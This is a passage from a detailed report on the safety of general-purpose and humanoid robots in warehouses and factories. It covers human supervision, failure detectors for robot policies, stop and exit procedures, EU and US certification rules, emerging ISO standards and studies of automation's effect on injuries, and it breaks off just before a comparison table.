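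A signal can't show a movement the robot hasn't chosen yet. Many VLAs plan only a second or so ahead, so a light driven by the policy would give a person walking at 1.6 metres per second little time to change course. A signal for the whole task, such as an arrow on the floor pointing to the next shelf, gives more warning but will be wrong if the robot goes to the wrong shelf.

A human shape may add to the confusion. People tend to assume that someone facing them has seen them, but a humanoid's head can point at a worker even when its cameras are blocked or its policy doesn't account for people.

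### Why watching is a weak safeguard

If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice a dangerous movement and press a stop button, a robot hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres in that time, and then farther while it brakes. Somebody standing within the robot's reach would already have been hit.

Real operators can be slower. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran the VLA π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong. These were failed tasks rather than emergencies, and a failed grasp can take a moment to notice. But the conditions favoured the operator, who had only one robot to watch and saw it fail in 11 of 19 attempts.

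At work, failures should be much rarer, which makes them harder to catch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. If a robot makes one dangerous mistake in 100 hours, its supervisor has to catch one about every two and a half working weeks, and the job gets duller as the robot improves.

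A person can usefully watch for problems that develop slowly, such as a leaning stack of totes or a robot blocking a fire exit, but protection from a fast-moving arm has to come from the robot or a barrier.

### Helping from a distance

Remote operators can free a stuck robot without anyone walking up to it, which would avoid some of the dangerous visits people make to clear jams.

However, a remote operator sees and controls the robot with a delay. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and a command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre during those delays alone. To keep that distance below 5 centimetres, the operator would have to limit the arm to 0.1 metres per second. That is fast enough to straighten a tote on a conveyor, but an operator with such a delay cannot be relied on to stop the robot from hitting somebody.

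The connection may also fail. Under the Machinery Regulation, losing it must not create a danger or make the machine drop what it is holding, and a stop command already given must still work. These requirements can be hard for a two-legged robot to meet. An earlier version of Digit, for example, fell when it lost contact with its safety controller.

Restarting a robot from a distance carries a danger already known from fixed cells, where workers have switched on robots with colleagues still inside. The regulation requires that the operator can check from the control position that nobody is in danger, or that the machine cannot start while somebody is. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. The regulation also provides for a supervisor for autonomous mobile machines, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary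 from Europe's farm machinery industry. The supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

How many robots one person can look after depends mainly on how often they need help. Suppose a group of robots makes a total of 20 calls for help an hour, at random moments, and each call takes two minutes. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, and a robot waits two minutes on average for the operator. At 25 calls an hour, the average wait is five minutes. A robot that calls for help therefore has to be safe while it waits. How often Digit needs help at GXO is not public.

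### Detectors that call for help

A runtime failure detector monitors a policy while it works and raises an alarm when the task seems to be going wrong. In *SAFE* (2025), a small network computes a failure score from a VLA's internal activations at each step. *SAFE* uses successful runs to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, would trigger the alarm.

One way to test such a detector is to pick a failed run and a successful run at random and check whether it scores the failed one higher. In simulation, SAFE did so about 78% of the time on tasks new to it. On new tasks with a real arm, no detector in the study exceeded 64%, and guessing would give 50%.

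Ahmed and colleagues' detector, MIND, separates the activity inside a VLA into thousands of features, many of which match something a person can name, such as "the gripper will close next". MIND raises an alarm when the features' pattern over time differs from that of successful runs. A language model then describes what went wrong.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors in simulation, including a simple one that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while.

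| Detector and test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Typical time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure began |
| MIND, pot and lid on a real arm | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
| Lack-of-movement detector, simulated tasks | 88% | 7% | Step 133 of 220 |

MIND's result on the real arm suggests that a detector can beat an attentive person by a useful margin, but it comes from 19 attempts and the best of several versions. In a second task, stacking cups, MIND caught every failure with the second cup and none with the first. Its explanations were less reliable than its alarms, giving the right cause in three of the eight pot-and-lid failures that the team could score.

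Some detectors may owe much of their score to the way researchers test them. A simulated run usually ends as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failing run continues until time is up. An alarm that goes off after a set time will therefore catch most failures. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a timed alarm like this with an established detector called FIPER on five tasks, averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. The timed alarm matched or beat FIPER on four tasks, and on one it scored 97% against FIPER's 71%. When the score also rewarded early alarms, the timed alarm was not significantly ahead on any task. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, MIND raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, while a rule based only on elapsed time took 49 to 158 steps.

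Detectors have particular trouble with new tasks, which are the reason for buying a general-purpose robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style detector to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new tasks it gave them in 26.5%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on what happens inside the policy before a failure, with a threshold set to limit both false alarms and missed failures. On new tasks it kept to its false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of test runs. Earlier methods did so in at most 21%, but a supervisor still couldn't count on the new detector to stay within the limit.

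### When an alarm is worth acting on

Even a good detector mostly gives false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 fails, and a detector catches 99% of failures but also flags 3% of successes. In 1,000 tasks, it will raise about 30 false alarms and one true one. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong 30 times in a row may well dismiss the next alarm.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when acting on alarms saves time. They assumed that each alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again, and that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful attempts. For the lack-of-movement detector, stopping a doomed attempt at step 133 saves the remaining 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. Interrupting a good attempt wastes about 1.24 resets, so one false alarm cancels the savings from 14 caught failures. The robot also succeeded about 6.3 times as often as it failed.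 The highest false-alarm rate at which the detector would pay for itself is therefore:

0.88 ÷ (14 × 6.3) ≈ 1%

The detector raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have to limit false alarms to between 2.0% and 3.3% of successful runs.

These figures count lost time but not injuries, and a company should accept many false alarms from a detector that prevents a crushed hand. The calculation still shows that the response to an alarm matters as much as the detector. When the researchers replaced the reset with a short routine in which the arm paused, backed away and tried again, the extra lost time fell to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level. But in 32 of 66 failures by one policy, neither this routine nor carrying on offered a good chance of success at any point.

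Most of these detectors look for failed tasks rather than dangerous ones, so a robot that successfully puts a power bank on a hot stove may trigger no alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) accordingly describes the detector it presents as one component of a larger system, not as a guarantee by itself.

### What should happen when permission ends?

A supervisor may withdraw a robot's permission even when nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, for example because an order has been cancelled. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies should approve exit states in advance, because a robot that stops halfway through an action can create a new risk. For example, it might freeze while holding a casting above a walkway.

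*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed compliance framework, makes the same distinction between withdrawing permission and stopping. Its example is a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot should return the patient to a supported position before it stops, just as a warehouse robot should set its load down at the nearest safe point.

A plan for a wheeled robot that moves totes and loads machines might look like this:

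| Situation when permission ends | Exit state |
|---|---|
| The robot has not yet gripped the tote | Arms pulled in, robot stopped |
| It is holding a tote above shoulder height | Tote on the nearest clear surface, robot stopped |
| A part is halfway into a machine | Part fully in or fully out, machine off, robot stopped |
| A person is in the way, in any of these cases | Immediate protective stop, load still in the gripper |

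The last row has to override the others, or a robot could injure somebody while tidying up after a cancelled order.

The best way to stop a robot depends on what it is doing at the time. For example, in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) closed the dumping site while a simulated excavator was working with a full bucket. A system that checked permission only at the start dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site. A system that kept checking and then made a planned stop dumped at most 0.33 cubic metres, and none if the site closed before dumping began.

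The researchers also tried freezing the excavator's target position immediately. When it was swinging a full bucket, it took 6.3 seconds to settle, compared with 2.1 seconds for the planned stop. But if dumping had already begun, freezing spilled slightly less soil, at most 0.24 cubic metres. The simulation paused while the computer planned the stop, so a real machine would take longer.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a robot's exits by withdrawing permission at random points and checking whether it follows the approved plan. If 299 withdrawals produced no wrong exits, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of exits go wrong.

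*ARC-2* leaves open whether withdrawing permission is a safety function that needs a performance level. Under the usual definition, it would count as a safety function wherever a failed withdrawal directly raises the risk of injury. That would be awkward for a robot whose learned policy must find a clear surface and put the load down, because nobody can yet give such a policy a performance level.

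### Approving new skills and updates

An engineer who changes a welding program can try it at low speed in manual mode before letting the cell run again. With a VLA, anyone allowed to instruct the robot can create a new task in one sentence. "Fetch the paint from the store" might add a flammable load and a route past the canteen.

One remedy is to let shift managers choose from a list of approved tasks, while only the person responsible for the site's risk assessment can add to it. Each approval should specify the objects, tools and routes, who may be nearby, and the states in which the task may end. This makes the robot less flexible than its maker advertises, but the company can extend the list as it gains experience.

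The employer also needs to control when the maker's updates reach its robots, since the maker may not know that the site has a new mezzanine or a night shift. The employer can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first and keeping the old version ready. An urgent security fix may justify moving faster, and the robots can then work behind barriers until somebody has checked the new version.

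An update can also cause the failure detector to miss failures or raise constant alarms. SAFE, which reads the numbers inside the policy, needed separate training for two versions of the same VLA because those numbers followed different patterns. The company therefore has to test the detector with the updated policy.

### Records, training and consultation

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of ways to authorise a robot's actions, lists four conditions to check before a robot acts. The robot's picture of its surroundings must be reliable, the action must be physically possible, it must respect the limits of the task, and somebody must be able to reconstruct the decision later. The last condition requires a log of at least the software version, the instruction and who gave it, the camera images, the movement the policy proposed and any change a safety filter made. Gill-Lakhowal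 adds to this list how quickly a withdrawal of permission reached the motors, who approved the exit and what permission the robot had throughout.

With such a log, an investigator can tell whether a robot hit a shelf because the policy estimated the distance wrongly, because a filter diverted the arm, or because two people gave the robot conflicting instructions. The log will also contain hours of video of people at work. Employers should agree with workers on how long to keep the video and who may watch it, or workers may reasonably suspect that the robot is there to monitor them.

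People who never operate the robot also need training, because the robot comes to them. They need to know what its signals mean, where the stop buttons are, that a motionless robot may start moving again, and that they should not try to catch a falling one. They also need to practise freeing a trapped person. In Michigan, co-workers could not free the die-casting operator without a manager's help.

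Workers should also have a say before the robot arrives. They know which aisle people use as a shortcut, where somebody has to kneel to reach a valve, and which machine jams on humid days. A risk assessment written from a floor plan will probably miss all three. Once the robot is running, workers will be the first to know that colleagues have started to ignore its alarms, but they are unlikely to report it if reports usually lead to reprimands.

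## What does certification require of each?

Suppose a warehouse company needs boxes stacked on pallets. One supplier offers a palletising cell, in which a bolted-down arm works behind a fence with a light curtain across the opening for pallets. Another offers a two-legged humanoid that would work in an open aisle, using a learned policy to handle the boxes and a neural network to detect people in its camera images.

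In most cases no government inspector examines either kind of machine before it starts work. European law requires the maker to show that a machine meets safety requirements before selling it, but usually lets the maker check this itself. American law puts most of the responsibility for safety on the employer who uses the machine.

### The European route

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers both kinds of machine. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The maker must assess the risks, design the machine to meet the safety requirements in Annex III, and carry out a conformity assessment to check that it does. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking.

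| Step | Who checks | Palletising cell | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the safety requirements (Annex III) | Maker | ISO 10218 gives accepted methods | No settled rule for balancing |
| Assess light curtains and safety controllers (Annex I, Part B) | Their maker, or an outside body if listed standards do not fully cover them | The cell builder buys them already assessed | The same for bought-in parts |
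| Assess machine-learned safety functions (Annex I, Part A) | Outside body | None to assess | Disputed for networks that stop learning before sale |
| Sign the declaration of conformity | Maker | Cell builder signs | Robot maker signs |
| Reassess after a "substantial modification" | Whoever makes the change | Occasional new guards or equipment | New tasks may qualify |

Makers of fixed automation know more about where their machines will work than makers of general-purpose robots do. EU law usually treats a robot arm without a gripper as "partly completed machinery" because it can't yet do a specific job. The company that combines the arm with a gripper, a conveyor and a fence is the maker of the finished cell, and it knows where every wall and walkway is.

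The humanoid's maker sells a complete machine and may never see the warehouse where it will work. The maker has to define the robot's intended use in advance and allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a worker asking the robot to steady a ladder. If somebody links the humanoid to a conveyor so that the two work as a unit, the combination counts as a separate machine, and somebody has to certify that too.

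Some requirements that an arm meets easily are hard for a two-legged robot. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors. An arm can do this at once, but a humanoid has to crouch first or use an exception for operational stops, which lets the motors stay on if the machine monitors that it is standing still. An emergency stop must work as fast as possible "without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements, which could include a crouch.

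Stability is the larger problem for a two-legged robot. A machine must be stable enough not to fall during any action, and a power failure must not create a danger. A strict reading of these requirements rules out a robot that collapses when its battery fails. However, a maker who can't fully meet an objective with current technology must instead come as close to it as possible. No listed standard shows how close a two-legged robot has to come. Because a maker's first duty is to design hazards out, an authority might also object that a wheeled robot could stack the boxes without this risk.

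### Who checks a learned safety function?

Makers can assess most machines themselves, including the palletising cell. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts, which a European Commission advisory group summarised in its draft minutes for April (Machinery Expert Group, 2026). For products in Part A, the maker must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess machines. For products in Part B, the maker needs one unless it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

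Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products built to it meet the legal requirements it covers.

Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or examine every unit. For a machine with such a system built in, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. A notified body could therefore approve the humanoid's person detector without examining how the robot walks or grips.

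The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A person detector normally learns during training and then stays frozen until the next update, so it is unclear whether its behaviour evolves. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that frozen networks count because they respond to new situations using what they have learned, even though that learning has ended. Intertek is a testing company and would gain work from this reading.

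Its argument about risk is nonetheless sound. A detector that misses kneeling workers is dangerous whether or not it is still learning, and nobody can find the flaw by reading its code. But the law's wording fits the narrower reading better. Under Annex III, makers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour over a machine's life, which makes little sense for a network that no longer changes.

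Intertek published its argument in September 2025. Two months later the Expert Group endorsed a recommendation on the two Part A entries, according to a list from the Coordination of Notified Bodies (2026). IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation* reports that the first draft chapters of the Commission's guide to the Regulation appeared on 19 October 2026. These documents influence how notified bodies and authorities apply the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A cautious maker would plan for an outside assessment.

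If frozen networks fall outside Part A, the requirements depend on how the detector is sold. A detector sold separately would still fall under Part B, which lists devices that detect people. Its maker would need a notified body unless harmonised standards covered it fully, which is unlikely for a neural network because TR 5469 is only guidance and TS 22440 is unfinished. But if the humanoid's maker built the same network into the robot, it would apparently fall outside both parts, and the maker could assess it without a notified body. The danger to a worker would be the same in both cases, which is a good reason to read Part A as covering frozen networks.

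The humanoid's box-stacking policy is not a safety function as long as something else protects people from its mistakes. Its balance controller is harder to classify, because balancing becomes a safety function if the robot protects people by standing still or crouching when they approach. A learned balance controller might then need an outside assessment as well.

### The 2026 change to the AI Act

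The humanoid could also have come under the high-risk duties of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that AI in a product is high-risk under that law if it is relevant to safety and the product needs an outside assessment. A maker whose humanoid used a self-evolving person detector would have had to satisfy two overlapping laws.

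Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed most of that overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply to those in Section B, and the law for each sector has to supply the rest.

The Commission must add AI requirements for machinery to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission lists AI standards for machinery, makers can use those listed under the AI Act to show that they meet these requirements.

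EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, and that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. A humanoid sold in spring 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the new AI requirements, which may be more than a year away. The law that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties for products to August 2028, so the move did not create this delay.

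The dispute over frozen networks could also affect whether a detector must meet the requirements due in 2028. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, so a detector outside Part A might not have to meet them. One undefined term may therefore determine both who checks the detector and whether its maker has to show that the training data included enough kneeling workers.

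The new law also lets EU countries allow tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real working conditions before approval, which could give humanoid makers evidence they need. None of these changes affects the palletising cell, because it has no AI in its safety functions.

### The legal status of ISO 10218

The cell builder relies mainly on ISO 10218:2025. The Commission listed the European version on 7 September 2026, about 19 months after ISO published the standard, according to IBF Solutions. An unresolved copyright question following a Court of Justice ruling had put the listing in doubt.

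The September listing was under the old Directive, which expires on 20 January 2027, so it gives cell builders a presumption of conformity for only about four and a half months. Listing under the new Regulation is a separate step, and in April the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the Commission's first decision on such listings.

If ISO 10218 is not on the new list by January, cell builders can still use it, but they will have to show that following it satisfies each legal requirement. This would add paperwork but would not make the cell less safe. Builders will not need a notified body for the cell, because makers can assess any machine outside Annex I themselves, with or without a listed standard.

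A listing would help the humanoid's maker much less, because ISO 10218 can guide the design of the arms and grippers but not the legs.

### New tasks and software updates

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its maker. A physical or digital change counts as substantial if the original maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective equipment that involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

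| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The warehouse programs a new stacking pattern inside the fenced cell | No, if it creates no new hazard |
| The warehouse replaces part of the cell's fence with a scanner and rewires the safety controller, which the maker had not planned | Probably |
| The humanoid's maker installs a planned monthly update | No, because the maker planned it |
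| The warehouse retrains the humanoid to lift heavier boxes than the maker intended, and adds a counterweight to keep it upright | Probably |
| The warehouse puts a free-standing fence around the humanoid | Probably not, because the safety control system stays the same |

Planned updates still need checking, because the maker's declaration has to remain true. If a notified body has approved the design, it must also approve any change that could affect compliance. A maker that releases a new person detector every month could therefore need 12 reviews a year. It can reduce that number by keeping the detector separate from the task policy and updating the detector rarely.

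The European Union also requires a log of the safety software versions that anyone installs after sale, which must remain available for five years. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour, its safety system must record data on its decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data remain available for a year. Such a machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". A bolted-down arm does this almost automatically, but the maker of a general-purpose robot has to decide which tasks and spaces to define. The maker can reduce the amount to assess by narrowing the definition, but this makes the robot less general.

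### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking. OSHA regulates employers, not robot makers, and has no standard specifically for robots.

| Step | Document | Who checks | Palletising cell | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and installation | R15.06 and R15.08 (voluntary standards) | Maker and installer | R15.06 covers it | No settled rule for falls |
| Electrical safety | OSHA's electrical rules | Usually a recognised laboratory | Certified parts or an evaluation on site | The same, but the robot may change sites |
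| Protection of workers | The general duty and OSHA's rules on guarding and lockout | Employer, and sometimes an OSHA inspector | Accepted safeguards exist | The employer must judge what is enough without a fence |

Under the general duty in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or reduce it.

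Voluntary standards matter because they help to prove that an industry knows about a danger and has practical ways to prevent it. R15.06 is the American version of ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition adopts the new international text. If an employer runs a palletising arm without a fence or any other safeguard, an inspector can use R15.06 as evidence of both points.

R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those with an arm. Together, the two standards cover much of what a wheeled robot with an arm does, but they don't address a two-legged robot's dependence on power to stay upright.

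An employer still has the general duty when there is no standard. Humanoid makers openly discuss the danger of falls, so an employer could hardly claim that nobody recognised it, and a fence is a feasible remedy. The duty would be harder to apply if the employer removed the fence and relied on the robot to crouch when people approached. An inspector would have no accepted figure for how quickly it must crouch or how often it may fall, and the employer might not know whether the arrangement was adequate until somebody got hurt.

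OSHA also recognises private laboratories that test equipment, mainly electrical products. A laboratory can certify a product design and inspect the factory that makes it, or it can do a field evaluation, in which it examines one machine on site and labels it. A field evaluation suits a custom-built cell that will stay in one place for years. It is less convenient for a robot that the company wants to move to another warehouse next month, because the label applies to the machine and installation that the laboratory examined.

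Agility's Digit has gone through a site-specific evaluation of this kind. The evaluation gives a customer outside evidence about that installation, but it is not a general certificate that Digit can work among people. Agility has kept every Digit in the field inside a workcell, so the evaluation could not have tested how the robot behaves in an open aisle.

Federal researchers are still deciding what to study about humanoid robots at work. On 23 November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) asked the public for information about them, and it will accept comments until 22 February 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice has eight questions and proposes no new rules.

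NIOSH asks which tasks humanoids could do, how their benefits and risks compare with those of other robots, and how they affect workers' trust and workload. It also asks which hazards and safety controls deserve priority, and what tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions. It asks because experience with fixed robots may not fully answer these questions. The answers could guide research, but NIOSH does not write binding workplace rules, so any new requirement would have to come from OSHA or Congress.

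### ISO 25785-1 and the missing rules for balancing

Existing standards do not cover the dynamic balancing that keeps a legged humanoid upright. ISO is writing a standard that will, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", its term for dynamic balancing, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It will not cover a humanoid torso on a wide, stable base, but the maker of such a robot can rely more on existing standards.

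BSI's proposal, *ISO/NP 25785-1*, explains why a new standard is necessary. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around. ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. None of the three therefore fully covers a two-legged robot stacking boxes in a warehouse.

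ISO's new standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or limit public access, so it would not have covered the humanoid that danced in a Californian restaurant. It will also exclude robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. Nor will it cover hazards from dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal, or from extreme conditions, such as those in freezers, so a humanoid that stacks frozen food there would need additional rules.

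Part 1 covers only the robot. Part 2 will cover its use in a particular application, as the second part of ISO 10218 does for fixed robots. Until ISO writes Part 2, a company installing a humanoid will have no matching standard for the conveyor beside it, the width of the aisle or the place where it sits down.

Work on Part 1 began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a technology supplier and member of the working group. By June 2026 the project had reached stage 30.20, at which the committee reviews a draft. It still had to go through a wider round of comments and voting, then final approval.

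If ISO keeps to the schedule, it will publish Part 1 in mid-2028. The standard would not give makers a presumption of conformity in the EU until Europe adopted it and the Commission listed it. If that took 19 months, as it did for ISO 10218:2025, the listing would come in early 2030. A maker that sells a humanoid in Europe before then will have to make its own case that the robot is stable enough.

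A study group at IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, looked at what else is missing. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, and their co-authors identify three needs, of which they consider stability the most urgent:

- a shared classification, so that a buyer or regulator can tell what kind of humanoid is under discussion and which rules apply to it;
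- tests and performance measures for stability;
- guidance on how people and humanoids interact, including the tendency to trust a human-looking machine too much.

The group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average robot was 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms. All but two makers used hard outer materials such as metal, carbon fibre or plastic, so a typical current humanoid would hit a person with a hard surface if it fell on them. The group does not think every use needs a new standard. It proposes that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits. Prather works for ASTM, so he has an interest in this division, but it would help prevent the three organisations from writing conflicting rules.

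China is developing its own standards for humanoids. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for them, with a part on safety and ethics. The framework mainly sets out which standards to write, so buyers can't yet use it to test a particular robot. China's standards could become influential because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. But a robot built to them would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation in Europe, and an American employer would still have its general duty.

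### Are the rules too slow?

Prather and Keller's group warns that if humanoids have no dedicated standards, companies will either sell them without adequate assurance of safety or hold back because they do not know what they must prove. In a review of research, Sárosi also found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. Researchers had given physical safety much more attention than standards, so standards committees are not solely to blame for the lag.

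Those who favor slower rulemaking reply that early rules could lock in immature designs. Novanta reports that a central challenge for the ISO group is to avoid prescribing too much while AI-driven control is changing fast. The group aims to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. As a supplier, Novanta benefits from that freedom.

The Machinery Regulation gives some support to this view. Its rule on normal stops prescribes a method, cutting the energy, which suits a robot arm better than a two-legged robot. The rule on emergency stops suits both because it prescribes a result: the stop must not create additional risks.

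This argument counts against prescribing designs, but a standard could still set limits. It could specify how long a robot may take to reach a safe state with its heaviest load, how to measure its rate of falls, and how many people its detector may miss. Makers could meet these limits with legs, wheels or any kind of controller. The limits might need revision, as the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 may, but even provisional ones would let buyers compare robots.

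Rules about outcomes are harder to enforce. An inspector can see whether a robot has a brake, but checking its fall rate requires an agreed test and enough hours of operation. Test methods are therefore the most urgent need, and committees can write them before agreeing on the final limits.

The EU could also require outside checks without prescribing a design. The Commission can add a category of machine to Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Two-legged robots seem to meet both of those conditions. It is harder to show that their inherent risk is serious enough, because the Commission has to consider at least four years of accident data, and humanoids have worked mostly behind barriers. If they were added, a notified body would still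 have to decide what to test, but someone other than the maker would examine whether the robot falls.

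## When is a general-purpose robot the safer choice?

A robot that occasionally injures people can still make a workplace safer if it takes over work that injures them more often. American warehouses recorded 4.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. That is about twice the 2.3 for all private industry in the bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). Of the 4.5 cases, 1.4 led to days off work and 2.5 to lighter duties or a transfer.

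J. J. Keller's *Employee injuries, illnesses down 3.1 percent in 2024* (2026) reports that overexertion, repetitive motion and similar bodily strain cause the largest share of cases in which people miss work or change duties. Robots can take over much of the lifting and carrying, but the effect on injuries also depends on the work people still do.

### What automation has done to injuries

Industrial robots seem to have reduced injuries in American factories, but mainly the less serious ones. *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used injury records that about 80,000 workplaces a year sent to OSHA between 2005 and 2011. Because the records don't show which workplaces had robots, the researchers estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry had nationally. They also predicted American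 robot adoption from adoption in nine European countries, so that events specific to the United States would distort the result less.

An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. In manufacturing the reduction was 28%. These are rates per hour worked, so they did not fall simply because factories employed fewer people. The areas that later gained robots had not already been getting safer in the late 1990s, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the improvement.

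Injuries that led to days off work did not clearly change, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 6% unlikely. Areas with more robots also had 10.5% more deaths from drugs and alcohol, which the researchers attribute to pressure and fear in the job market. They also followed 6,228 workers in Germany, where new service jobs made up for much of the loss in manufacturing, and found a 5% fall in disability and no clear effect on mental health.

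Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied injuries at 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They found 40% fewer severe injuries at warehouses with robots, but 77% more non-severe ones. An injury counted as severe if the worker missed work.

A faster pace explains at least part of the increase. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere. Sprains and strains rose most during busy periods such as Prime Day.

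At the average American warehouse, the same percentage changes would cut severe cases from 1.4 to 0.8 per 100 workers and raise other cases from 3.1 to 5.5. The total would rise by 41%. Workers would be better off only if a severe injury is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a minor one.

Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites in 2022. The study covers only earlier years, and Amazon's simple comparison doesn't account for differences in the sites' buildings and goods. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* suggests that Amazon's injuries may come from a failure to design the technology and the jobs together and to involve workers from the start. If pace is the cause, an employer can lower its targets without removing any robots.

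Newer studies of factories mostly find benefits, though not everywhere. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) examined manufacturing in the European Union from 2011 to 2019. A 10% increase in robots was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries but only 0.066% fewer deaths. The benefits appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong protection for workers. Most injuries happen in low-tech manufacturing, where robots brought no measurable improvement.

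*Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes about two-thirds of the fall in serious workplace accidents in China between 2013 and 2019 to robots. Because officials have reasons to under-report accidents, the researchers also used a household survey and counts of internet searches about injury compensation, and both gave results in the same direction. Most of the improvement came from existing occupations becoming safer, and little came from people losing their jobs or changing occupations.

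All four studies concern machines with narrow jobs, mainly factory robots and warehouse vehicles. In *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, on the website of the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, Reljic warns against generalising even to other kinds of automation. A humanoid might take over more of a job than these machines do, but it might also spend far more time near people.

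### Moving totes with three kinds of machine

Suppose four people carry totes from shelves to a packing line, each working 2,000 hours a year. At the official warehouse rate, they would have 4 × 0.045 = 0.18 injuries a year, or about one every five and a half years. Their employer could install a conveyor with a fixed arm, a humanoid in a workcell, or a humanoid without barriers.

A machine breaks even when it causes as many injuries as it prevents:

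break-even injury rate = injuries prevented per year ÷ hours per year that people spend within the machine's reach

The table's figures for leftover manual work, number of entries into a cell and shared hours are all assumptions. Each entry lasts ten minutes.

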